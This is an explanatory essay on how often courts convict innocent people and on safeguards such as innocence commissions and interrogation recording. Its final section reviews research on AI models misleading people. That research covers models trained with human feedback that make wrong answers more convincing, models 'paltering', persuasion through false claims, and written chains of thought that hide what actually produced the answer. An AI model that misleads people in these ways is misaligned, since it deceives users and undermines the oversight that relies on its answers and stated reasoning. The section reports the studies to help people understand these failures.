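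Exoneration is also an imperfect sign of innocence. If one in five of the exonerated prisoners were guilty, the estimate would fall to 3.3 percent. But Gross and colleagues also counted as guilty all 216 prisoners who had spent more than 21.4 years on death row without exoneration, and an innocent person with no new evidence could easily be among them. They conclude that 4.1 percent is conservative, which seems more likely than not. Starting from 2.2 percent and discounting a fifth of the exonerations still gives about 1.8 percent, more than sixty times Scalia's figure.

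Samuel Gross told the Death Penalty Information Center that nearly 8,500 people had been sentenced to death since 1973 and that 138 of them had been exonerated. If 4.1 percent were innocent, that would be about 350 people, more than 200 of whom had not been exonerated. Gross and colleagues consider it almost certain that several of the 1,320 people executed since 1977 were innocent, though they don't think 4 percent of them were.

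### DNA in old case files

The law professor Michael Risinger used DNA exonerations to estimate the error rate for a narrower group. He looked at death sentences that courts imposed from 1982 to 1989 for crimes involving both rape and murder. If every case had left a sample to test, he calculated, DNA would have cleared 3.3 percent of these prisoners by early 2006. His figure rests on only 11 exonerations, so sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 1.6 to 6 percent. The estimate also leaves out innocent people whom DNA could not have cleared.

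A Virginia laboratory had unintentionally preserved a much larger sample. The state destroyed almost all its old forensic evidence, but the analyst Mary Jane Burton and the people she trained had attached swabs and cuttings to their paper files. In *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Convictions*, Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues (2017) used DNA results from these files for convictions between 1973 and 1987. The state had tested the samples whether or not the convicted person claimed innocence, which removes much of the bias in exoneration data.

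Of 430 convictions that involved sexual assault, 231 gave a clear DNA result. In 29 of these, or 12.6 percent, the DNA excluded the convicted person and supported a claim of innocence. After adjusting for the kinds of cases that gave no clear result, the researchers estimated 11.6 percent. If every unclear case were a correct conviction, the rate would be 29 in 430, or 6.7 percent. An earlier study of the same files had a similar problem with unclear cases. The Death Penalty Information Center's *What percent of convictions are mistaken* reports that study's sexual assault figures as 8 or 15 percent.

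Walsh and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound because some of the 29 may be guilty. For instance, the semen might have come from the victim's partner. They also added five exonerations from before the testing programme, which raised the unadjusted rate by at most two percentage points.

The estimate could also be too low. After reading court records, the researchers decided that 14 DNA exclusions no longer supported innocence. In one case, the man had confessed to attempted rape, a co-defendant had testified against him, and a urologist said he might have been impotent, which may well explain why his DNA was missing. But prosecutors in Norfolk also had confessions and an accomplice's testimony against men who were innocent. Nor can a DNA match show that a man was falsely accused of rape after consensual sex. The figure also doesn't apply to recent rape convictions, since laboratories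 can now test the semen before trial.

### Asking prisoners and judges

Loeffler, Hyatt and Ridgeway (2018), in *Measuring Self-Reported Wrongful Convictions Among Prisoners*, studied a much wider range of crimes, from drunk driving to murder. For five months from November 2015, they gave an anonymous questionnaire to men entering Pennsylvania's state prisons, and 94 percent of 2,846 men answered at least part of it. A third called their convictions wrongful. Most of these men admitted some involvement and objected to something else, such as an unfair trial, but 8 percent of all respondents said they had committed none of the crimes they were convicted of.

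The researchers used the men's earlier convictions to estimate how many were lying. If one conviction in ten were wrong, only one in a thousand men with three convictions would be innocent all three times. If many more than that claim to be innocent every time, the excess claims are probably false. This adjustment lowered the estimate from 8 to 6 percent, which Loeffler and colleagues treat as an upper bound.

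The test would miss a man who admits his old burglaries but lies about a rape. Claims of innocence ranged from 2 percent for drunk driving to 40 percent for rape. But only about 48 respondents said they were in prison for rape, and men convicted of rape may be especially unwilling to admit guilt. Some innocent men may also have distrusted the promise of anonymity and said nothing. The survey leaves out women and everyone who was not sent to state prison.

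Other methods produce very different estimates. Tony Poveda's *Estimating wrongful convictions* (2001) compares an earlier survey, in which 15 percent of prisoners reported being wrongfully convicted, with rates of 1.0 and 1.4 percent based on court-ordered releases in New York murder cases. Courts release some guilty people because of procedural errors and fail to release many innocent ones, so the lower figures are not clearly more accurate.

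Bruce Spencer and other researchers have asked trial judges how often they would have acquitted a defendant the jury convicted. Loeffler and colleagues report results as high as 10 percent. These studies cover only jury trials, which produce about 4 percent of felony convictions. They also count the judge as right whenever the two disagree, which may overstate the error rate, because the jury may be right, and a judge who would acquit may still think the defendant probably did it. But the method misses every case in which the judge and jury are both wrong.

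### Cassell's much lower figure

In *Overstating America's Wrongful Conviction Rate?* (2018), Paul Cassell estimates the wrongful conviction rate in the United States at 0.016 to 0.062 percent. He combines the error rate at trial, the share of convictions that come from guilty pleas, and the ratio of wrongful convictions at trial to wrongful convictions by plea.

The last of these matters most, as a hypothetical example shows. Of 10,000 convictions, 500 come from trials. If 1 percent of the trial convictions are wrong, 5 innocent people were convicted at trial. If there is one wrongful plea for every four wrongful trial convictions, the total is about 6 innocent people, or 0.06 percent of all convictions. But if innocent people are as common among those who plead guilty as among those convicted at trial, the total is 100, or 1 percent.

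Innocent people are probably rarer among those who plead guilty, since guilty defendants have more reason to accept a deal. Exonerations can't show how much rarer, because hardly anyone re-examines a plea. But in Houston, a laboratory tested suspected drugs after the defendants had pleaded guilty. According to the Registry's latest report, quoted in *False or misleading forensic evidence remains a major factor*, courts cleared nearly 140 people in four years after it emerged that scores of them had pleaded guilty to possessing substances that weren't illegal drugs.

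George Thomas replied to Cassell in *Where Have All the Innocents Gone?* with an estimate of 0.125 to 0.5 percent, based on innocence claims made to a North Carolina state commission. Cassell argued in *Jurisdiction-Specific Wrongful Conviction Rate Estimates* that this estimate was somewhat too high. But it could easily be too low, since it depends on innocent people applying and finding evidence that convinces the commission.

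### What registries can show

An exoneration registry records what went wrong in known cases and how long the errors took to correct. The American registry held more than 3,800 cases in April 2026, according to *European Exonerations*, and 13 percent of them involved false confessions. Like the DNA exonerations, these cases can't show how often people confess falsely.

Yearly exoneration totals are a poor measure of how well courts are currently performing. The 97 exonerations recorded for 2025 were the fewest in any of the National Registry of Exonerations' annual reports since 2013, but many exonerations concern convictions from decades ago. The 2022 total included 99 drug cases from the Chicago area, where police sergeant Ronald Watts and his officers had planted drugs and weapons on people. Totals also depend on how much effort goes into finding wrongful convictions. Innocence organisations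 or prosecutors' review units helped with 93 of the 147 exonerations in the Registry's 2024 report, so closing such units could lower the number even if courts became no more accurate.

The European registry's 144 cases come from 20 countries. False confessions played a part in 51 of them (35 percent), but the registry's founders specialise in false confessions and may have known about more of these cases. They cannot see most court files, so they rely on public sources such as news reports, which favour serious crimes. More than half of the cases are homicides. The registry lists 33 cases from Germany and none from Belgium, Portugal or Croatia, which does not show that courts in those three countries make no mistakes. It excludes the United Kingdom, which has a separate registry, and convictions that courts overturned on an ordinary appeal. Exoneration came almost 12 years after conviction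 on average, so most errors from recent years would not appear yet. The registry's researchers say that the true rate in Europe is unknown.

### Different rates for different crimes

The evidence supports these ranges, with more confidence in the first than in the others:

| Convictions | Supported range | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| American death sentences, 1973–2004 | about 3 to 5 percent | How many people who left death row were innocent |
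| Sexual assault in Virginia, 1973–1987 | about 7 to 12 percent | Cases without a clear DNA result |
| Men entering Pennsylvania prisons, 2015–2016 | up to about 6 percent | False claims of innocence |
| All American felony convictions | no reliable range | Innocent people who plead guilty |
| European convictions | no estimate | No suitable sample |

No single wrongful conviction rate could describe every kind of crime, because the evidence differs. A rape conviction may depend on a victim's memory of a stranger's face, while a drunk-driving conviction may depend on a blood test. An average for all felonies would mostly reflect guilty pleas in less serious cases, which are the least studied. *Measuring Innocence* (Zalman and Norris, 2021) examines whether the rate is the right question to ask.

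The 4.1 percent figure applies only to people sentenced to death, who make up fewer than half of those convicted of capital murder. Jurors who still have doubts about guilt tend to choose life imprisonment instead. Gross and colleagues therefore infer that innocent people are more common among those sentenced to life than among those on death row, but nobody has measured the difference.

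## The North Carolina innocence commission and other safeguards

Most wrongful convictions come to light only if someone reinvestigates the crime, and under ordinary procedure that is nobody's job. Appeal judges review the trial, prosecutors defend the verdict, and prisoners can't make the police search a storeroom for evidence. North Carolina gave the job to its Innocence Inquiry Commission. According to the National Registry of Exonerations' *The value of N.C.'s Innocence Commission* (2025), no other American state has an agency devoted to finding out whether convicted people are innocent.

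The idea for the commission came from a study group that the state's chief justice, I. Beverly Lake Jr., set up in 2002 after DNA tests exposed serious errors in the state's courts. The group agreed on a draft bill in 2005, according to the state's public defence agency (IDS, 2026). The commission opened in 2007 with three staff and an annual budget of $310,000, and received 243 claims in its first year.

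### From application to three judges

The current statute, published by the North Carolina Post-conviction Review Commission (2026) under the agency's new name, covers only living people with a felony conviction who claim complete innocence, so someone who admits a lesser part in the crime doesn't qualify. It also requires some credible evidence of innocence that no court has considered. Staff reject more than 60 percent of cases because, for example, the jury already heard the evidence or the complaint is only about procedure.

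Before a formal inquiry begins, applicants must waive their legal privileges in matters related to the claim and agree to full disclosure. If they stop cooperating, the inquiry ends. The commission also passes any evidence of wrongdoing to the authorities. These terms should deter more guilty applicants than innocent ones.

The results go to eight commissioners, who include a judge, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer, a sheriff, a victim advocate and a member of the public. Five must vote to send the case to court, or all eight if the applicant pleaded guilty. Three judges with no substantial earlier involvement in the case then hear the evidence. They clear the applicant only if they unanimously find clear and convincing proof of innocence.

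Requiring the three judges to be unanimous helps prevent a guilty person from being freed, but it also keeps some innocent applicants from being exonerated. If each judge had an 80 percent chance of recognising an innocent applicant and they judged independently, all three would do so only 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

In 2020 the commission referred the cases of four men who, as teenagers, had confessed to a killing in Winston-Salem. A panel denied them relief in 2022. They then filed an ordinary motion based partly on the commission's investigation. In 2025 a judge granted the motion and dismissed the charges. The state's appeal was pending when the commission published its annual report in January 2026.

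### Lost evidence and a vote to abolish the commission

The commission's power to search for evidence may be its most useful. It can subpoena records, take custody of exhibits and order DNA tests. Its chair can also compel a witness to testify and bar prosecutors from using that testimony to charge the witness with lying at the original trial. The North Carolina Innocence Inquiry Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 30 cases in which staff found evidence or files that other agencies had declared lost or destroyed, sometimes after a court-ordered search. Such evidence featured in 80 percent of the commission's exonerations. Evidence may therefore still exist in some of the cases that the Innocence Project closes because it was reported lost or destroyed.

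By the end of 2025 the commission had received 4,296 claims, held 20 hearings and sent 17 cases to judges. It counts 16 exonerations, some of which came through ordinary motions and pardons. Its breakdown of outcomes doesn't quite match these totals. In three of the referred cases, prosecutors avoided a hearing before the judges by offering release in return for an Alford plea, in which a defendant accepts conviction while still claiming innocence. DNA tests supported the conviction in 16 other cases.

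On 16 April 2025 a panel cleared Clarence Roberts, who had spent more than eight years in custody over a drive-by shooting. The same day, the state Senate approved a budget that would have abolished the innocence commission. George (2025) reported in *NC commission that investigates wrongful convictions could be eliminated* that the commission had 13 staff and cost $1.6 million a year. Senators argued that other innocence projects already existed, but private organisations can't compel a witness to testify or send their own staff to search a police storeroom.

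The commission survived, and the 2026 budget act renamed it the Postconviction Review Commission from 1 July, according to the North Carolina General Assembly's *S257* (2026). The commissioners had asked for the new name, partly because much of their work confirms convictions.

### The Criminal Cases Review Commission and Andrew Malkinson

England, Wales and Northern Ireland have had a similar body, the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), since 1997. It grew out of a royal commission that the government announced on the day the Birmingham Six went free. The CCRC does not require applicants to prove their innocence and refers a case if it sees a "real possibility" that an appeal court would not uphold the conviction, usually because of new evidence or a new argument.

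| | North Carolina | CCRC |
|---|---|---|
| Applications in the latest year | 236 | 1,841 |
| Who can refer a case | Five of eight commissioners, or all eight after a guilty plea | Three commissioners |
| Who decides | Three judges, unanimously | An appeal court |
| Cases referred since the start | 17 | about 900 |
| Successes | 16 people | more than 600 people |

The two success figures aren't equivalent, because the CCRC also reviews sentences, and a court can quash an unsafe conviction without finding the person innocent.

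Andrew Malkinson spent 17 years in prison for a rape he did not commit. By 2007, forensic scientists had found another man's DNA on the victim's clothing, but the CCRC rejected his applications in 2012 and 2020. The charity APPEAL then obtained new DNA results. The CCRC referred the case to the Court of Appeal, which quashed the conviction in July 2023. The barrister Chris Henley reviewed the CCRC's conduct and made nine recommendations, which the CCRC accepted. Its chair and chief executive later resigned.

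Part of the dispute is whether the referral test was to blame. *Overhaul of CCRC part of wide-ranging changes suggested for appeals* (New Law Journal, 2025) reports that Penney Lewis of the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, cited persuasive evidence that the test can make investigations too narrow. Graham Zellick, a former CCRC chair, replied in The Justice Gap that the failure had nothing to do with the test and came from misunderstanding the law and the DNA evidence. Zellick may be right about Malkinson, since another man's DNA should have satisfied almost any test. But the test requires staff to predict what a court will do, which gives them less reason to ask what happened.

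The demand for new evidence also makes some weak convictions hard to challenge. Researchers at Exeter University found that the cases that looked weakest at trial were the hardest to refer back to the courts, according to The Justice Gap's *Miscarriages of justice watchdog struggling to refer weakest convictions back to courts*. In one case, a witness who had first described a man of a different race failed to pick out the defendant at an identity parade, then picked him at a second parade months later. The jury knew how weak the identification was and convicted anyway, so there may be no new evidence to find, which is also a problem under North Carolina's rule.

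HMCPSI's *Criminal Cases Review Commission casework* (2026), published in July, was the first outside examination of the CCRC's files. The inspectors judged the staff's conclusions sound in all 60 sampled cases, but found quality checks inconsistent and made 34 recommendations. The Solicitors Journal's *CCRC urged to enhance casework assurance* adds that the checks put timeliness ahead of thorough analysis. The 60 sound results are encouraging, but even a random sample of that size could miss an error rate of 5 percent, which would be about 90 of last year's applicants. Critics also objected that the inspectors had not looked at complex cases.

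The CCRC referred 45 cases in 2025/26, up from 31 the year before, according to The Justice Gap's *Record number of CCRC applications*. The growing number of applications has slowed its reviews. Its commissioners' combined working time also fell, from the equivalent of 8.8 full-time posts in 2014 to 1.8 in 2024/25, according to The Justice Gap's *Will new CCRC commissioner appointments satisfy critics?* (2026). The government appointed six new commissioners in July 2026.

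The Law Commission provisionally proposed replacing the "real possibility" test in February 2025 and planned a final report for 2026, but the CCRC still applies the test. In September 2026, the University of York's *Researchers call for automatic reviews of convictions linked to imprisoned police officers* (2026) proposed that the state automatically re-examine the past cases of any officer imprisoned for serious misconduct. The case of the corrupt detective Derek Ridgewell shows why this could help. Courts have quashed all 17 convictions that the CCRC referred because of him, some of them half a century old.

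### During the investigation

Both commissions act years after a wrongful conviction. A complete recording of an interrogation can expose contamination before a case reaches court. Alaska's Supreme Court required recording in 1985, and Illinois became the first state to require it by statute in 2003. About thirty states and the District of Columbia now have some kind of recording rule, and since 2014 the Justice Department has told the FBI and other federal agencies to record most interviews with people in custody. Many state rules cover only serious crimes and only suspects in custody at a police station. They might not cover early questioning like Jeffrey Deskovic's, when police still treated him as a helpful classmate.

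In 2014 Saul Kassin and colleagues had 61 police investigators question suspects in a mock theft and told only half of them that they were being recorded. Those who knew used less minimisation and, unexpectedly, were better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. Some police feared that suspects would stop talking on camera, but in a later experiment with 122 real suspects, those who knew about the recording were as likely to waive their rights and to confess as those who didn't. These results suggest that police lose few true confessions by recording, though nobody has measured how many false ones it prevents. Daniel Lassiter found in a series of experiments that viewers judge a confession more voluntary when the camera shows only the suspect, so it should show the interrogator as well.

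Recording does little about tunnel vision. Some police forces try to prevent it by appointing a reviewer from outside the investigation to challenge its theory. The Dutch police introduced this after the Schiedam park murder of 2000, for which a court convicted Kees Borsboom on a false confession before the real killer came forward. Renze Salet and Jan Terpstra studied the scheme in 2014 and concluded that it did much less to prevent tunnel vision than its designers had hoped. A reviewer who works from the team's own summary will learn the case in the team's order, and one who must keep working with these colleagues has reasons to approve. The second FBI examiner in the Mayfield case was also meant to be a check, but confirmed the first examiner's mistake.

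A cheaper approach is to ask investigators to consider the opposite conclusion. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. Participants normally found the study that agreed with them more convincing and became more extreme in their views. Asking them to be as fair as a judge or juror made no difference. The bias disappeared when they had to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated the same study as highly if it had reached the opposite result.

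Results in criminal cases are mixed. Dan Simon reported that asking people to consider seriously whether the other side had the better case reduced coherence shifts but did not eliminate them. Barbara O'Brien's participants became less biased when they listed reasons why their suspect might be innocent, but playing devil's advocate on each item did not make Carbone's mock jurors less biased. The effect may depend on the exact question, and a detective who has to answer it in every case could soon start answering without much thought.

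### In the laboratory

Laboratories can stop a confession from influencing a fingerprint result by withholding the confession from the examiner. Under a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, a case manager first removes information the examiner doesn't need. The examiner then marks the features of the crime-scene print and records how clear each one is before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner must keep any later change visible in the notes. The FBI laboratory adopted a similar rule after the Mayfield error, and that rule would have exposed the changes Terry Green made after seeing Mayfield's print.

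Laboratories can also give the examiner several people's samples without revealing which is the suspect's. In a 1987 experiment, Larry Miller asked students trained in hair comparison to compare hairs that did not match. They wrongly declared a match in about 30 percent of comparisons when they received only the suspect's hair and a story about his guilt, and in about 4 percent when the suspect's hair was one of several. The experiment was small and hair comparison is unreliable, so the size of the effect may be different for fingerprints.

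These controls take extra time and at least one extra person, which a small laboratory may not have. An examiner can also lose useful information if the case manager removes too much. Little evidence yet shows how the controls change error rates in ordinary casework. Houston's laboratory can measure this because it mixes test samples with known answers into its analysts' normal work, without the analysts knowing which cases are tests.

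### At trial

A corroboration rule forbids conviction on a single source, however coherent the story. Scotland requires evidence from at least two sources that the accused committed the crime. This protects a defendant against one lying or mistaken witness, but less against a confession contaminated with details from the police. Scottish courts may treat a confession as corroborated if it contains "special knowledge" of the crime that matches other evidence. In the leading case, from 1958, Peter Manuel led police to a body he had buried, which was strong corroboration because the police didn't know where it was. If a suspect only repeats details that the police already have, the court can end up counting one source twice.

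The rule also prevents some guilty people from being convicted, especially of rape, where there is often only one witness. Lord Carloway, a senior judge, recommended abolishing it in 2011. Prosecutors had re-examined several hundred serious cases dropped for lack of corroboration and thought that more than half would have had a reasonable prospect of conviction without the rule. The government gave up the plan in 2015, but in 2024 Scotland's highest criminal court relaxed the rule. What a complainant told someone soon after the event can now help corroborate her testimony. Such a statement may be good evidence that she is truthful, but it doesn't come from an independent source.

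American judges hold hearings on whether a confession was voluntary, not on whether it is true. In *Colorado v. Connelly* (1986), the Supreme Court left reliability to the states' rules of evidence. Since 2003, Utah's Supreme Court has required judges to find a confession trustworthy before a jury hears it. The main advantage of screening this early is that jurors find it hard to disregard a confession once they hear it, and may reinterpret the other evidence to fit it. There is little evidence on how the rule affects outcomes, and a judge without a full recording will have trouble tracing where the details in a confession came from.

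Other safeguards are meant to improve how jurors judge what they hear. For example, expert witnesses can explain why innocent people confess. Such testimony reduced convictions in a 2009 experiment by William Woody and Krista Forrest, but fewer convictions help only if jurors can tell which confessions to doubt.

New Jersey's jury instruction on eyewitnesses failed a test of that kind. In 2015 Athan Papailiou, David Yokum and Christopher Robertson showed 335 mock jurors a murder trial with either a strong or a weak identification. The odds of conviction were about 2.5 times higher under a standard instruction than under New Jersey's, so if 60 percent of jurors would convict under the standard instruction, about 37 percent would under New Jersey's. But New Jersey's instruction made jurors discount strong identifications as much as weak ones. In effect, it raised the standard of proof, which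 would free guilty defendants as well as innocent ones.

### After conviction

Some prosecutors have set up conviction integrity units to re-examine their own office's cases. These units work against escalating commitment by giving the decision to someone who didn't make the original one. Dallas County created an early and influential unit in 2007. Conviction integrity units helped secure 62 of the 147 exonerations in the Registry's 2024 report, according to Davis Vanguard's *Annual Report Reveals Trends in Exonerations, Misconduct, and Racial Disparities*. Prosecutors can open their own files, and a judge is more likely to grant a request that both sides support. But the unit answers to an elected prosecutor, who can close it or staff it with people loyal to the office. Many units have never recorded an exoneration. Some may have had no innocent applicants, but others may exist mainly to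 approve old verdicts.

Changed-science laws deal with convictions like Cameron Todd Willingham's, in which evidence accepted at trial was later discredited. Without them, courts may refuse to reopen such a case because the expert wasn't lying and the trial followed the rules. Texas passed the first of these laws in 2013. A prisoner must show that relevant scientific evidence was not available at the trial, or that it contradicts evidence used there, and that he would probably not have been convicted if it had been presented.

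In 2024 the Texas Defender Service counted 74 rulings under the law. Courts had granted relief in about a fifth of them, mostly because of DNA evidence, and in none of the death penalty cases. Some of the applicants who were denied relief may have been guilty, but the count suggests that judges accept a DNA result more readily than a challenge to older beliefs about how fires burn or why a child collapsed. Reopening old cases can also let guilty people go free, because witnesses may have died by the time a court orders a new trial twenty years later.

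## Human evaluators misled by convincing AI answers

A juror has to judge a story about a crime they didn't see. People who ask an AI model a question are often in a similar position, because they have to decide whether to believe its answer without knowing the correct one. Developers also train models on such judgments. If people approve convincing answers whether or not they are correct, training may make a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

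### Training on human approval

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, first learns to produce text by predicting the next word in a very large collection of writing. Developers then commonly adjust it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers or pick the better of two. Having people rate every answer during training would be too slow and expensive, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

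People can approve more of a model's answers even if the model doesn't become more accurate. Suppose half of its answers are correct, and people approve 80 percent of the correct ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. Overall approval is 60 percent. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that people approve 65 percent of them, overall approval rises to 72.5 percent. Approval is then weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because its likelihood ratio has fallen from 2 (80/40) to about 1.2 (80/65).

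### Answers before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether convincing AI answers mislead real evaluators. They had people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, without saying which were which, and compared the judgments with known correct answers.

Each question in the reading task was about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and had two possible answers. The model picked an answer and argued for it. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the model. One used a reward model based on judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other used a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare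 answers from two models.

In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests available. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

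| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training.

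The model's wrong answers were more coherent after training. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often, and its invented evidence looked more relevant. One question asked what would happen if money were redirected to open-access journals. The trained model supported the wrong answer with supposed quotations about economic studies, including figures in the billions, and one evaluator agreed with the answer, citing those statistics.

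In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3 percent of those, and its clear layout made its mistake easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding actual correctness, and had people judge answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Accuracy rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the rate at which people approved wrong answers grew much less than in the original experiment. On the reading task, the explanations were often unconvincing and evaluators chose "unsure". The problem therefore seems to come largely from what the training rewards.

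The time limit probably matters too. Most people need about a quarter of an hour to read a passage of 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), so evaluators could only search it for support. With more time they might have caught many of the mistakes, but Wen and colleagues did not vary the time or the evaluators' expertise.

### A flaw in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that it had cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length during training. Another AI model rated 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question, so the language model usually had no way to find the right answer. The reward model never received the passage at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna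 and colleagues reran the original training, the language model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

The researchers then fixed the version with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, replaced the language model with a newer one and had it write out its reasoning first. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. When they shortened the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full passage.

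Wen and colleagues have defended the limited information as realistic, since human raters often can't check a long document either. That defence is fair for the reward model, but less so for the language model, which can't learn to answer correctly from a text it hasn't received. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the other two versions, though they found that the software had also cut about a third of the programming problems. The evaluators in the original experiment did approve more wrong answers, but this is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk, and say that deployed models have learned to mislead when companies trained them on user feedback.

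*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF increased the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80 percent. In one set of tasks, it also increased unsupported claims and "paltering", the use of true statements to mislead. The experiment measured the model's language, so it doesn't show how many people would have believed something false.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

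Many AI products show an explanation beside the answer, which might help users notice errors. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates, who would understand the subject but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and 25 people saw each type of explanation. The figures for wrong answers can be calculated from the other two columns.

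| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. The figures only partly support this. Full reasoning led people to accept many more correct answers and hardly more wrong ones, and it produced as many right judgments as the two-sided arguments. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop from 53 to 47 percent could easily be due to chance.

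The harm also depends on how often the model is wrong. When half of its answers were wrong, about 42 percent of the answers people accepted after reading the full reasoning were wrong. If only 5 percent of its answers were wrong and people judged them the same way, fewer than 4 percent of the accepted answers would be wrong.

A larger, preregistered experiment gives clearer evidence that explanations can increase trust without improving decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and most also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. People who saw explanations followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong,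 and their accuracy didn't change significantly. The researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to lower accuracy, but their main analysis did not find this.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations did help people answer questions from the American law school admission test. People who read the model's explanations answered 72.5 percent correctly, compared with 48.5 percent for those who saw only its prediction and 60 percent for the model alone. They still missed the right answer in just over half of the cases where the model was wrong.

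The difference may be that some explanations are easier to check than others. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can follow an explanation and find the faulty step. An explanation of why a student will probably fail may be sensible and still turn out wrong, because much of what decides the result isn't in the data. Wen's evaluators could in principle have checked the arguments against the passage, but they didn't have time.

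All of these experiments use questions with known answers so that researchers can count the mistakes. In ordinary use, someone may rely on a model because nobody knows the answer yet. A mistake can then go unnoticed for a long time, like a wrongful conviction.

### Persuasion and falsehood

Some experiments measure how far people change their minds, whether or not there is a correct answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled humans. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a human or an AI model, without being told which.

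The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. Ordinary people shifted them by 4.7 points, professional fundraisers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3, although the debaters had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI model raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

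Much of the advantage seems to come from how much the models write. They sent 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more of these claims changed more minds. The limit changed several things at once, so this doesn't prove that the claims made the difference.

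Someone persuaded to change their view on a policy has not necessarily been misled, because people can reasonably disagree about policy and a chat full of accurate facts may leave them better informed. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but participants were poor at noticing the difference. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. A model could therefore be very persuasive while making many false claims, and readers would be unlikely to realise it.

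The effect also faded among people who answered again five to ten months later, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI models and from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4 for the humans. The participants were volunteers chatting in writing with strangers, so a friend, or a lawyer speaking in court, might compare better with an AI model than these persuaders did.

### When the stated reasoning is not what produced the answer

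Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a model can reach an answer without following the steps it wrote, even though the text looks like a record of how it got there. Training is typically based on judgments of the answer rather than the steps.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, whether or not the answer is correct. A model may faithfully set out the bad reasoning behind a wrong answer, or give a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached a correct one.

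One way to test whether a model's explanation is faithful is to plant an influence and see whether the explanation mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers put a suggested answer in the question. Models usually chose that answer and gave reasons for it, but almost never mentioned the suggestion, even though they would often have answered differently without it. Changing the order of multiple-choice options had a similar effect on two older models, whose explanations justified the resulting mistakes in detail.

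Researchers can also look at the computations inside a model. In one case, they gave a model a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. Its written solution looked like an ordinary calculation, but its computations showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to choose an intermediate value of 0.8. Terry Green did something similar when he used Brandon Mayfield's clear fingerprint to decide what the blurred one from Madrid showed. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that Anthropic, an AI company, found such invented reasoning in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

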